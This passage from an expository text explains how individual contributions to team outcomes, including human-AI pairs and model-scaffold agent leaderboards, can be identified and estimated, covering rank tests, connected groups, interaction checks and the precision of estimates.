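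Adding 1 to everybody's effect and subtracting k from the baseline leaves every expected outcome the same, because the two adjustments cancel in each team's total. The combined change is a null vector with a nonzero entry for every individual. A contrast between two individuals stays the same because both of their effects rise by 1.

The three pairs from the previous section, AB = 10, AC = 8 and BC = 6, show the effect of the baseline:

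| Assumed baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A is always 2 above B and 4 above C. Whether C contributes anything depends entirely on the assumed baseline.

Data on several team sizes don't solve the problem if each size has its own unknown baseline, because adding a constant to every contribution can still be offset by subtracting k times that constant from the baseline for teams of size k. Such data can solve it if two sizes share a baseline, as they might with a fixed set-up cost, or if one of the baselines is known. A ranking requires neither condition, because under the additive model Exchange Values depend only on contrasts, which an unknown baseline doesn't affect.

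Even with an unknown baseline, the contrast between two players isn't identified if they have always played together. It also fails the rank test if they play in separate divisions that never exchange players and may have different baselines.

### Reading teams of two from a graph

When every team is a pair, a drawing can replace the matrix. Draw a point for each individual and a line between any two who have worked together. A *connected group* is a set of points that can all reach each other along the lines, with no line leading out of the set. An *odd cycle* is a closed route with an odd number of lines, such as the triangle AB, BC, CA.

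Without a baseline, the effects in a connected group are all identified if the group contains an odd cycle or at least one member has a solo run, and none are identified otherwise. To prove this, suppose we raise A's effect by t. Each of A's partners' effects must then fall by t to keep the pair totals the same. The effects of their other partners must in turn rise by t, and so on through the group.

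If the group has no odd cycle, these requirements never conflict. The group is *bipartite*, meaning that it splits into two sides and every pair has one member from each. The effects on one side can rise by any number t while those on the other fall by t, so a bipartite group of p people has rank p − 1. If there is an odd cycle, following the changes around it from A back to A requires A's effect to both rise and fall by t. This is possible only if t = 0, so the rank is p. A solo run also makes the rank p because it determines one person's effect directly.

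Summing the ranks of the groups gives the membership matrix a rank of n − b, where b is the number of bipartite groups, counting each person with no recorded pair as a group of one. *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs* (Zaslavsky, 2013) credits this formula to van Nuffelen and derives it from a more general theorem about graphs whose lines carry plus or minus signs.

Whether the recorded teams identify individual effects depends on the cycles they form, not just on how many teams there are. If four people work in a ring, as AB, BC, CD and DA, there are four equations for four effects, but none of the effects is identified. DA's expected outcome always equals AB − BC + CD, so the fourth equation adds no information. If we replace CD with CA, there are still four pairs, but A, B and C now form a triangle. A's effect is then half of AB + CA − BC, and the other effects follow by subtraction.

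When the log is long, it may be easier to work with a smaller table that has one row and one column per individual. Each diagonal entry counts the pairs that an individual took part in, and each other entry counts how often two individuals worked together. Graph theorists call this table the signless Laplacian. It has one zero eigenvalue for each bipartite group (*Contributions in Algebraic Graph Theory*, 2026), so the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of missing equations. Vojnović and Wang use the corresponding table for teams of any size. For both tables, all effects are identified exactly when the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, and a value only slightly above zero suggests that the estimates will be imprecise.

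An unknown baseline for pairs weakens each of these results. The table below assumes that all pairs have the same baseline and that solo runs have none.

| The connected group has | Identified without a baseline | Identified with an unknown baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No odd cycle, no solo run | Contrasts within each side | Contrasts within each side |
| No odd cycle, one solo run | Every effect | Effects on the soloist's side, contrasts on the other side |
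| No odd cycle, a solo run on each side | Every effect | Every effect |
| An odd cycle, no solo run | Every effect | Every contrast |
| An odd cycle and a solo run | Every effect | Every effect |

If two groups with no members in common both contain odd cycles, the model identifies all the effects, including contrasts between people in different groups. Those contrasts depend entirely on the assumption that the two groups have the same baseline. If one group works in a better-equipped office, its members' estimated contributions will include the effect of the equipment.

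No equally simple criterion exists for teams of three or more, so the rank test is the safe choice. In the four-member record, for example, all members are connected through A and B, yet the contributions of A and B cannot be separated.

### One member of each kind

In two-sided data, every team pairs a member of one kind with a member of another, such as a human with an AI system or a planning agent with a coding agent. The graph of such data is bipartite. It has no odd cycles, because any route that returns to its start must cross between the two sides an even number of times.

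Suppose that humans H1 and H2 have each worked with AI systems M1 and M2, with these expected outcomes:

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10 | 8 |
| H2 | 7 | 5 |

H1 outperforms H2 by 3 with either system, and M1 outperforms M2 by 2 with either human. Effects of 5 for H1, 2 for H2, 5 for M1 and 3 for M2 reproduce the whole table, but so do effects of 9, 6, 1 and −1, in the same order. H1 and M1 contribute equally to their joint result under the first set of effects, whereas under the second H1 contributes nine tenths of it and M2 lowers the result of every team it joins.

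Every possible pairing is already in the table, so there are no untried pairs left to test. Adding more humans or systems would not identify the level of the human effects relative to the system effects, because we could still add the same number to every human's effect and subtract it from every system's without changing any pair's total. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2019) gives the general rule for two-sided data that, within a connected group, differences between members of the same side are identified, but the level of one side relative to the other never is.

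Data of this kind therefore cannot show that "the AI contributed 40% of the result" or that the average human adds more than the average system. Software may still report an effect for each human and system, often by setting the average effect on each side to zero. Here, that convention gives 1.5 and −1.5 for the humans, 1 and −1 for the systems, and an overall mean of 7.5. These numbers cannot be used to determine how the 7.5 divides between humans and systems.

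The data still identify which system is better and by how much. They also show whether outcomes vary more with the human or with the system. Here, changing the human changes the outcome by 3, and changing the system changes it by 2. If the pair H2 and M2 were missing from the record, the additive model would predict its outcome from the other three as 7 + 8 − 10 = 5. When that outcome is recorded, comparing it with the prediction tests the model.

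Adding a team of H1 and H2 can determine the level, because the graph would then contain the triangle H1, M1, H2. With no baseline, a result of 7 from that team would support the first set of effects, while a result of 15 would support the second. This assumes that two humans gain or lose as much from coordinating as a human and an AI do, which is far from obvious.

### Connected groups of workers and firms

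The largest applications of the two-sided model are in labor economics. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, fitted their wage model to over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. They found that worker effects were a very important source of differences in pay and that firm effects mattered less. Such conclusions about differences require only contrasts between workers and between firms. The data could not show how much of a typical wage was due to the worker and how much to the firm.

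*Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data* (Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz, 2002) describes how to find the connected groups. The procedure builds a group by starting with any firm, adding everyone it has employed, then adding every firm that has employed any of those people, and so on until there are no more people or firms to add. It then repeats these steps from a firm that isn't in a group yet, until every firm is in one.

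In their small example, firm 1 employed persons 1 and 2, firm 2 employed persons 1 and 3, and firm 3 employed persons 3 and 4. Person 5 worked at firms 4 and 5. Firms 1 and 3 can be compared even though nobody worked at both. Person 1's wages give the difference between firms 1 and 2, person 3's give the difference between firms 2 and 3, and the sum is the difference between firms 1 and 3. Firms 1 and 4 cannot be compared this way because no chain of shared workers connects them.

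With N persons, J firms and G groups, exactly N + J − G independent combinations of effects are identified. This equals Zaslavsky's n − b, since n = N + J and every group is bipartite, so b = G. The small example has 5 persons, 5 firms and 2 groups, so 8 independent combinations are identified.

Abowd and colleagues applied the procedure to records from France and from Washington State.

| | France | Washington State |
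|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,166,305 | 296,801 |
| Firms | 521,180 | 85,864 |
| Connected groups | 141,552 | 2,428 |
| Share of workers in the largest group | 84% | 99% |
| Share of firms in the largest group | 64% | 94% |

Most of the French groups outside the largest one are tiny, with an average of 1.4 workers and 1.3 firms. Sampling probably explains part of the difference between France and Washington. The French file covers one worker in 25 and the Washington file one in 10, and a sample that misses the workers who moved between two firms also misses the link between those firms. A manager who keeps only part of a team log can split it into disconnected groups in the same way.

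Many economists therefore analyze only the largest group, a practice that Kline (2025), in *Branching Fixed Effects*, calls "ubiquitous". In the French data, this would discard more than a third of the firms. Economists can also analyze the smaller groups, but each group needs its own reference point, as Jochmans and Weidner note. If the software sets the average firm effect to zero in every group, two firms in different groups that each have an effect of 0.1 will look equally generous, but the wage data provide no basis for comparing them.

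Leaderboards for AI agents have the same structure. A language model can act on a computer only through a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, so each score is for one model paired with one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with only two or three scaffolds.

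On USACO, a benchmark of competitive programming, 13 models and two scaffolds form 14 recorded pairs, so exactly one model has run with both scaffolds. If contributions are additive, that model makes all 13 comparable. Without it, models on different scaffolds could not be compared. SWE-bench Verified Mini, a software engineering benchmark, has 24 models, two scaffolds and 26 pairs, so two models have run with both scaffolds.

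A more elaborate statistical method cannot make up for a missing link. Hardy and colleagues fit a Bayesian model, which starts from prior assumptions about how widely effects vary and can therefore produce an estimate for any contrast. They warn that such priors "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components", so an estimate for two unlinked models would reflect the prior rather than any score. Running just one model through both scaffolds on the same tasks would supply the missing link.

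### Solo runs as anchors

A solo run can supply the level that two-sided data lack. In the human and AI example, the first set of effects is right if H1 alone scores 5, and the second is right if H1 alone scores 9. One solo run is enough to set the level for a whole connected group. Once H1's effect is known, the contrast between H1 and H2 gives H2's effect, and the joint results give the effects of both systems.

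This requires H1's effect in a team to equal what H1 achieves alone. The joint results cannot confirm this, because they fit any level of H1's effect equally well. The assumption can fail if working together takes time, if a partner takes over the work H1 does best, or if the solo task was easier. Bonhomme's estimates for economists suggest that productivity when working alone does not match productivity in teams one to one.

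With a single anchor, the estimates for the other side also absorb any baseline. Suppose H1 scores 5 alone and 10 with M1, and every pair loses 1 point to coordination. M1's true effect is then 6, but an analyst who ignores the baseline will report 5, and the estimate for M2 will also be 1 too low. A solo run of M1 would reveal the problem, because the two solo scores would add up to 11, which is 1 more than the joint score.

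With solo runs on both sides, the analyst can estimate how teamwork changes the total, but has to choose a form for the change. One option is a baseline that adds the same amount to every pair. *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* (2025) follows Bonhomme and instead multiplies the sum of the members' solo effects by a scaling factor. If that factor is 1 for pairs, the joint result equals the sum of the two solo results.

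The choice can change the comparisons within each side. Suppose H1 alone scores 8 and M1 alone scores 12, and the joint results are unchanged.

| | H1 | H2 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of −10 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Scaling factor of 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Both versions reproduce all four joint results and both solo runs, but they predict different solo scores for H2, so running H2 alone would help decide between them. A score near 5 would favor the baseline, and a score near 2 would favor the scaling factor. If H2 scored 11, neither version could be right, and the solo runs could not be used as anchors without a better account of how teamwork changes what people do.

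Collecting more solo runs than the rank test requires is therefore useful. With only the minimum number, the additive model will always fit, because no equation is left over to check it. The runs should also include failures, since a record of only successful solo work will set the anchor too high.

Some members cannot be meaningfully run alone. A scaffold without a model solves no tasks, so it would score 0. Using such solo scores as anchors would give every scaffold an effect of 0 and the model all the credit, even where the joint results show that one scaffold does better than another with the same model.

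## Checking for effects that depend on who the teammates are

A record can pass the rank test and still give the wrong individual effects. The pairs AB = 10, AC = 8 and BC = 6 pass the test, and the additive model fits them perfectly with effects of 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. But the solo values from the earlier reversed ranking, 0 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C, also fit if A and B gain 6 from working together and B and C lose 6. In that case, the additive model assigns A an effect of 6, although A adds points only when paired with B.

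The rank test uses no outcomes, so it cannot show whether the additive model holds.

### Writing out the interactions

Any set of coalition values can be split into individual terms, pair terms and higher terms. Game theorists call the terms *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend d(S) is whatever the group S obtains beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

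d(A) = v(A)

d(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

The pattern continues for larger groups, with alternating signs. A team's value is the sum of the dividends of every group it contains, so v(ABC) is the sum of three individual terms, three pair terms and one trio term. The additive model sets the pair and higher terms to zero. If a member behaves differently in a team than alone, as some AI agents do, the difference is included in those terms.

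Dividends also make the Shapley value quick to calculate, because it splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. In the example above, A gets 0 plus half of the 6 from AB, for a total of 3. This equals A's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

For ten people there are as many dividends as there are possible teams:

| Size of group | Number of dividends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
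| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 to 10 | 848 |

Suppose the ten people work only in trios, and the record covers all 120 possible trios. The outcomes depend on 175 dividends, which 120 equations cannot determine. The additive model looks easy to estimate here because it needs only 10 numbers.

The rank test extends to interactions. Each pair that might interact gets its own column in the membership matrix, with a 1 in every row where both members took part, and the test runs as before. For the 120 trios, this gives 55 columns but a rank of only 45, because different sets of terms can produce the same totals. For example, raising A's individual term by 2 and lowering each of A's nine pair terms by 1 leaves every trio's total unchanged, since any trio with A contains two of those pairs. The same is true for each of the other nine people.

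If pairs interact, observing every possible trio still identifies the Exchange Values for trios, but not what anyone would do alone or the difference between any two people working alone.

### Aliased effects

Statisticians know this problem from factorial experiments, where they often run only some of the possible combinations of factors to save money. Two effects are *aliased* if they always vary together in those runs, so only their combination can be estimated from the data.

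Suppose a developer can add up to three helper agents, A, B and C, to a fixed core team. The developer tests each helper alone with the core team and all three together, which covers four of the eight possible setups. The core team scores 20 by itself, each helper adds 5, and B and C add another 4 if both are present. The four scores are then 25, 25, 25 and 39.

An additive model with an unknown baseline fits these scores exactly, with a baseline of 18 and an effect of 7 for each helper. A doesn't interact with any teammate, but its estimated effect is 2 too high because it includes half of the gain from combining B and C. In experimental design terms, A's effect is aliased with the interaction between B and C. Running the core team alone would reveal the error, since the model predicts a score of 18 and the true score is 20.

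In the four-member record at the start, D appears only with A and B, so the columns for D, AD, BD and ABD are identical. The 7 points credited to D are therefore the sum of the dividends for D, AD, BD and ABD.

### General and specific combining ability

Plant breeders have long collected data on pairs. In a *diallel*, a breeder crosses a set of parent lines in all pairs and measures the offspring. A line's *general combining ability* is how well its crosses do on average, and a cross's *specific combining ability* is how far its result departs from the value predicted from the two lines' general abilities. *Concept of General and Specific Combining Ability* (Griffing, 1956) sets out eight ways to analyze such data, one for each combination of four crossing systems and two assumptions about how the breeder sampled the lines. The crossing systems differ in whether they include the parents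 themselves and the reversed crosses.

An invented diallel has four lines and an average yield of 10. The lines' general abilities are 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D.

| Cross | Yield | Average plus general abilities | Specific ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| AC | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| AD | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| BC | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| BD | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| CD | 9 | 7 | 2 |

These numbers depend on the convention that the specific abilities of each line's crosses sum to zero. We could instead raise A's general ability to 3 and lower the specific abilities of AB, AC and AD by 1 without changing any yield. The convention counts any effect A has with every partner as part of A's general ability. That is sensible for a breeder who wants to know which line to keep using, but the yields can't show whether A is a good line or a mediocre one that happens to suit all three of the others.

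For pairs, the Exchange Value is general combining ability multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of lines, so A's Exchange Value is 2.67. This relation holds whether or not the lines interact.

Some facts about the specific abilities do not depend on the convention. AB and CD yield 24 in total, while AC and BD yield 18. Each total includes every line once, so the lines' general abilities contribute equally to both under any convention, and the gap of 6 can only come from interactions.

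### The swap test

The same comparison works for larger teams. If A and D trade places between two teams, the additive model requires

ABC + DEF = DBC + AEF,

where the letters stand for the teams' expected outcomes. Both sides contain the same six people and the same number of teams of each size, so individual effects and baselines cancel. A gap larger than chance would produce is evidence of an interaction. The earlier prediction for the fourth cell of the human and AI table was a swap test too.

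Suppose the four teams average 20, 14, 15 and 15, in the order of the equation. The left side is 34 and the right side is 30, a gap of 4. A does better than D by 5 alongside B and C, but only by 1 alongside E and F. If single outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 2, and each team worked together once, the standard error of the gap is 4, so the gap could easily be chance. With 25 occasions per team, the standard error falls to 0.8, and the gap is five standard errors from zero. A swap test needs twice as many occasions per team as a simple contrast for the same precision, because it combines four averages rather than two.

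The number of independent checks of this kind in a record is the number of distinct compositions minus the rank of the membership matrix. All 120 trios of ten people give 120 − 10 = 110 checks. The three pairs AB, AC and BC give 3 − 3 = 0, so the additive model fitted them perfectly at the start of this section. The ring of AB, BC, CD and DA gives 4 − 3 = 1. Its fourth pair did not help identify individual effects, but it can show that the model is wrong.

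At the usual 5% level, we would expect five or six of 110 checks to fail by chance even if the additive model were exactly right. A single joint test is better. It compares the model's errors with the variation among repeated runs of the same team, so at least some teams must have been run more than once.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test misses any interaction that is aliased with an individual effect, such as a gain A brings out in every possible partner. It also misses interactions between people who stay together during the swap. B and C are teammates on both sides of the equation above, so whatever they gain from each other cancels, as does whatever E and F gain. Separate interactions can also offset each other. If A and E have never been on a team together, no check of the record involves their interaction.

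The check could also fail because the teams had different work. If ABC got an easy job, the gap would look the same.

### Levels, logs and log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the outcome is measured. Suppose two weak agents together solve 50% of tasks, a weak and a strong one solve 80%, and two strong ones solve 94%. Replacing the first weak agent with a strong one adds 30 percentage points, and replacing the second adds only 14, so in percentage points a strong agent adds less when its teammate is also strong. The odds of success are 1, 4 and about 16. Each replacement multiplies the odds by about 4, so a model that adds effects in log-odds fits without an interaction term.

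Neither description is wrong. For deciding who works with whom, percentages are the right scale because the results of different teams add up on it. If each pair attempts 100 tasks, a strong pair and a weak pair solve about 144 in total, while two mixed pairs solve 160, so the interaction is real for this decision. For estimating which agent is stronger, log-odds are simpler and avoid predicting success rates above 100%.

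Logarithms raise the same issue. An effect that doubles every team's output is additive in logs, but in levels it adds more to the output of strong teams. Bonhomme cautions that whether the additive model is adequate depends on how output is measured. For the economists, he refitted it with logs of journal quality and with yearly ranks. The shares of variation due to ability and sorting were broadly comparable, although he does not think this settles the matter.

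A *crossover* is an interaction that no change of scale can remove. Suppose B and C do better with A than with D, but E and F do better with D than with A. Any rescaling that keeps higher outcomes higher leaves both comparisons unchanged, so it can't produce a consistent ranking of A and D. A manager who finds a crossover should compare the two people separately for each set of teammates instead of asking who is better overall.

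### Interactions up to a given order

No record can determine every dividend for a sizable group, so the analyst has to assume that some are zero. One option is to assume that no interaction involves more than k members, an assumption Grabisch introduced in 1997 as *k-additivity*. With k = 1, this is the additive model. With k = 2, a group of ten people has 55 unknown dividends instead of 1,023.

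Yan and colleagues' result implies that the outcomes of all 45 pairs and 120 trios then determine all 55 dividends. Because there are 165 outcomes and only 55 dividends, 110 checks on the assumption remain.

The checks are worth running because k = 2 can fail badly in ordinary situations. Suppose three agents look for errors in a program, any one of them would find every error, and finding them all is worth 10 points. Each agent alone has a value of 10, and so does each pair, so every pair dividend is 10 − 20 = −10. A model with only individual and pair terms predicts 30 − 30 = 0 for all three together, but the true value is 10. The difference is the trio dividend of 10, which the model omits. The model also fails for a job that succeeds only if three specialists are all present, because the job's entire value is a trio dividend.

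### Four types of economist

In a large record, even pair terms are too numerous to estimate. Bonhomme's sample for this part of his study has 4,825 economists, who could form 11.6 million pairs, but only 5,224 two-author articles. He therefore assumes that each economist belongs to one of a few types, and that an article's expected quality depends only on its authors' types. Four types require four averages for solo articles and ten for two-author articles.

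Nobody observes the types, so they have to be inferred from the articles. Bonhomme argues in two steps that this is possible. The first step uses economists with at least three solo articles. Given the author's type, the articles' qualities are independent of each other, so any tendency for good articles to come from the same person must reflect types. Under technical conditions, three articles per person are enough to recover how common each type is and how the quality of its solo articles is distributed. The second step uses pairs who have each written alone and also once together. Their solo articles give information about their types, and their joint article shows what that combination produces. The argument doesn't assume that a higher type is better in every team.

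He measures output by the quality of the journal. These are the estimated averages:

| Type | Share of economists | Alone | With type 1 | With type 2 | With type 3 | With type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 36% | 2.56 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 29% | 14.94 | 11.27 | 4.07 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

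Two economists of type 4 produce articles 1.5 standard deviations better than those of two low or middle types. A type 4 does better with a partner than alone only when the partner is also a type 4.

We can apply the swap test to the table. One pair of type 4s and one pair of type 3s have a combined quality of 27.15, while two mixed pairs have 20.24. The gap of 6.91 is what Bonhomme means by complementarity. For types 4 and 2 the gap is 15.8, but for types 4 and 1 it is only 1.4. If we take logarithms of the averages, the gap for types 4 and 3 is slightly negative (−0.14), so they are complements only when journal quality is measured in levels. Levels are the right scale for someone who wants to raise total quality.

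The table also contains a crossover, in which type 1 economists do slightly worse than type 2 when writing alone but much better as coauthors of types 3 and 4. Ranking these economists as coauthors by their solo articles would therefore put the two lowest types in the wrong order.

The broad pattern is fairly robust. Bonhomme simply sorted the 3,263 economists with at least five solo articles into quarters by the average quality of their solo work, and joint articles were again best when both authors came from the top quarter. The variance shares were similar with five or six types. An estimate from two-author articles alone also shows complementarity, though in a somewhat different pattern.

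The table's entry for pairs of types 1 and 4 deserves the most suspicion. Bonhomme also estimates a version of the model that covers who teams up with whom as well as what they produce. In that version, he warns that collaborations between the lowest and highest types are "virtually non-existent". The estimated gain from such pairs is large, but he says it can't be assessed with confidence. Grouping people into types reduces the number of possible compositions from millions to ten, but there can still be almost no observed teams with one of those ten.

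He repeated the exercise for 1,871 inventors, measuring patents by later citations. Pairs of top-type inventors average 113 citations, compared with 65 for a top-type inventor working alone and 27 for a pair of type 3s. The gap between types 4 and 3 is positive in logs too. But the evidence is more sensitive to the model, since interactions account for about 5% of the variation among two-inventor patents in the main version and less than 1% when the model also estimates team formation.

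A share of 5% is small, and for economists it is only around 2%, but these shares describe the teams that actually formed. A manager who reassigns people creates combinations that used to be rare, and interactions may matter much more in those teams. In Bonhomme's calculation of the best allocation, top economists work with each other, while the lower types mix.

### One number for complementarity

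A more economical assumption gives each person a single quality index and lets one number describe how indices combine. For a team of two with indices x and y,

expected output = β × [(x^γ + y^γ)/2]^(1/γ),

where β is the advantage of working as a pair and γ (gamma) determines how much the weaker member holds the team back. At γ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so the additive model holds apart from scale. Lower values give the weaker member more weight. With indices of 10 and 2, and β = 1, it gives:

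| γ | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 6.0 |
| 0.41 | 5.1 |
| 0.13 | 4.7 |
| −1 (harmonic average) | 3.3 |

Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), in *Decoding Teams*, applied this approach to 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They estimated a citation index for each person by following that person across collaborations. Teams had a large advantage over solo work, but it shrank as the gap between members' indices grew. A team's citations typically fell near the harmonic average of its members' indices, so the weaker member's index was the better predictor of the result. In every field, people tended to team up with others of similar impact. The index predicted the citations of papers and patents outside the estimation data better than existing measures.

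That last result is good evidence that the index captures something real about individuals. The exact strength of the complementarity is less certain, because many people have only a few publications, which makes their indices noisy. *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner, 2026) checks how much this noise matters for 16,408 economists and their 91,626 articles from the 1990s. The paper estimates each economist's index from solo articles, then adjusts the equations for γ so that errors in the indices have little effect on its estimate.

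The adjustment raised γ from 0.13 to 0.41 (standard error 0.18). The adjusted estimate is still clearly below 1, so there is complementarity, but noise had made the complementarity look stronger than it was. A mild adjustment gave −1.89, which was worse than no adjustment, and the estimates stabilized only at the fourth of six levels of adjustment. The model also implies that pairing economists at random would lower the average quality of joint articles from about 7.1 to 6.4.

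Jones and Ahmadpoor's version of the formula has no term for luck, so some of the difference between their harmonic average and the 0.41 for economists may be noise. They also studied citations rather than journal quality and covered all fields, which may explain some of the difference too.

In this formula, raising either index always raises the result, so the better partner in one team is the better partner in every team. Types and pair terms avoid this restriction. Under the formula, a crossover like the one between Bonhomme's types 1 and 2 cannot occur. If a few swap tests on the actual teams show a reversal, a single index per person will rank somebody wrongly, even if it is estimated from millions of articles.

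## Checking whether an identified contribution is estimated precisely enough

A comparison that passes the rank test can still be almost useless, as with the two offices that share a single programmer. Suppose 100 users each try AI models M1 and M2 once and score the results, and one other user does the same with M2 and M3. Each score is the sum of a user effect, a model effect and luck with variance σ². The contrast between M1 and M3 is identified, although nobody tried both.

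Subtracting one of a user's scores from the other removes the user effect. What remains is the difference between the two models, plus luck with variance 2σ². Averaging over 100 users reduces this to 2σ²/100 for M1 and M2, but for M2 and M3 it stays at 2σ². The contrast between M1 and M3 is the sum of these two differences, so its variance is

2σ² × (1/100 + 1) = 2.02σ².

If σ is 10 points, the standard error is 1.4 for M1 against M2 and 14.2 for M1 against M3. An estimated lead of 12 points for M3 over M1 would be smaller than its standard error. A million more users of M1 and M2 would reduce the second standard error only from 14.2 to 14.1, whereas a second user of M2 and M3 would reduce it to 10.1.

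For teams of any size, the variance of an identified contrast is

σ² × c′(X′X)†c,

where X is the membership matrix with one row per recorded outcome and any added columns, c is the target row written as a column, and the dagger again marks the pseudoinverse. The formula assumes that luck is independent across outcomes and has the same variance in all of them. Everything except σ² comes from the membership matrix, so a developer can compare the precision of different plans in advance.

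### Bottlenecks and the graph Laplacian

In a large record, a graph helps to find the weak links. We can leave out the users and draw a line between any two models that share at least one. A user who tried two models once each adds ½ to the weight of their line. The *degree* of a model is the total weight of its lines. The *graph Laplacian* is a table with the degrees on the diagonal and the weights, with a minus sign, everywhere else:

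| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| M2 | −50 | 50.5 | −0.5 |
| M3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

To make models with many and few users comparable, we divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two models' degrees. The resulting table has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. One is always zero, because adding the same amount to every model's effect changes no comparison. The second smallest, λ₂, is zero if the graph splits into separate groups and positive if it is connected. If λ₂ is just above zero, the graph has a *bottleneck*, where cutting a few lines would split it into two large parts. Raising all the effects on one side of the bottleneck by the same amount then changes the fit only for the few users who cross it, so this shift is almost a null vector.

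Suppose six models form two groups of three. Within each group, 100 users have tried each pair of models, and one more user has tried M3 from the first group and M4 from the second. Every model has at least 200 scores, so none looks short of data.

| Contrast | Variance | Standard error if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2, same group | 0.013σ² | 1.2 |
| M1 and M6, different groups | 2.03σ² | 14.2 |

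Here λ₂ is about 0.0033. The severity of a bottleneck is the weight of the lines that cross it divided by the total degree on the smaller side, here 0.5/300.5, or about 0.0017. The Cheeger constant, which Jochmans and Weidner use, is the lowest such ratio over all ways of cutting the graph in two. λ₂ is never more than twice this constant.

λ₂ does not catch every weakness. For the chain of M1, M2 and M3 it equals 1, far from zero, even though the comparison with M3 is nearly worthless. The warning sign there is M3's degree of 0.5. λ₂ can even fall when a record improves. In a star, where one central individual links all the others, it is 1, but adding links between neighbors on the outside lowers it toward ⅓ in a large graph. It should therefore not be used to rank records by quality.

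### A bound on the variance

Jochmans and Weidner combine the two warning signs in one formula. Leaving out a small correction that shrinks as the record grows, the variance of an individual's estimated effect lies between σ²/dᵢ and

(σ²/dᵢ) × [1 + 1/(λ₂hᵢ)].

- σ² is the variance of the luck in one outcome.
- dᵢ is the degree of individual i.
- λ₂ is the eigenvalue described above, which is the same for everyone in the connected group.
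- hᵢ describes how well connected i's neighbors are. It is a weighted harmonic mean of dⱼ/Aᵢⱼ over the neighbors j, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the line between i and j, so it is high when the neighbors have many links to others.

The effect is measured relative to the degree-weighted average effect of everyone in the group. The first term, σ²/dᵢ, would be the whole variance if everyone else's effects were known exactly. Conventional large-sample standard errors use only this term. The second term allows for errors in the other effects, and it can be ignored only if λ₂hᵢ is large.

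For M1 in the six-model record, dᵢ is 100 and hᵢ is about 2. The conventional variance is 0.01σ² and the upper limit is about 1.5σ². The exact variance is 0.51σ², so the conventional standard error is too small by a factor of seven.

Jochmans and Weidner applied these measures to reading scores from North Carolina elementary schools for 2008 to 2012. Economists use such data to estimate teachers' *value-added*, or how much each teacher raises test scores, and some schools base personnel decisions on the estimates. Two teachers are linked if they taught the same student. The largest connected group has 11,945 of the 12,057 teachers, so nearly all of them can formally be compared, but λ₂ is only 0.0039. Assuming equal and independent luck, the exact variance of a teacher's estimated effect is on average 2.5 times the conventional one, and conventional standard errors are on average about 40%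 too small.

The bound is much more pessimistic than this. For a teacher with the median degree of 11 and the median hᵢ of about 5.5, it allows a variance nearly 48 times the conventional one. A low λ₂ is therefore a reason to calculate the exact variances rather than rely on the bound.

One reason for the bottlenecks is that few teachers change schools. Someone who only wants to compare teachers within a school can analyze that school separately, although each teacher still has few students. Comparisons between schools need many teachers to move, and more years of data will not help much if few do. Jochmans and Weidner found a far better connected graph in British data on 365 occupations, linked by people who had worked in more than one. Its λ₂ is 0.33, and the exact variances are on average only 3% above the conventional ones.

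### How noise distorts spread and sorting

Noise in individual estimates adds to the apparent differences between individuals. Suppose 20 AI agents are equally good, but ten of the estimates have a standard error of 1 and the other ten have a standard error of 10. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of about 7, which looks like a large difference in ability. The agents ranked first and last will almost always have a standard error of 10, so a developer who promotes the first and retires the last will mostly be picking agents with too little data to judge.

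The variance of the estimates is roughly the true variance plus the average squared standard error. For the North Carolina teachers, it exceeds the true variance by about 0.35σ², so teachers appear to matter more for test scores than they do. For the British occupations, the excess is only 0.06σ².

Noise also distorts estimates of *sorting*, the tendency of strong individuals to work together. Suppose the one user who tried both M2 and M3 had good luck with M3, so that M3's estimated effect is 10 points too high. If another 500 users tried only M3, their estimated effects will all be 10 points too low, because each is a score minus M3's effect. These opposite errors lower the estimated correlation between user and model effects, which can hide positive sorting or create the appearance of negative sorting.

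Labor economists ran into this problem when their estimates suggested that high-wage workers tended to work at low-wage firms. *High wage workers and low wage firms* (Andrews, Gill and colleagues, 2008) showed that estimation error alone can produce such a result. The error is worse when fewer workers change firms, so it is called *limited mobility bias*. Correcting for it in that paper's German data weakened the negative correlation but did not remove it. *High wage workers match with high wage firms* (Andrews, Gill and colleagues, 2012) later found a clearly positive correlation in German social security records.

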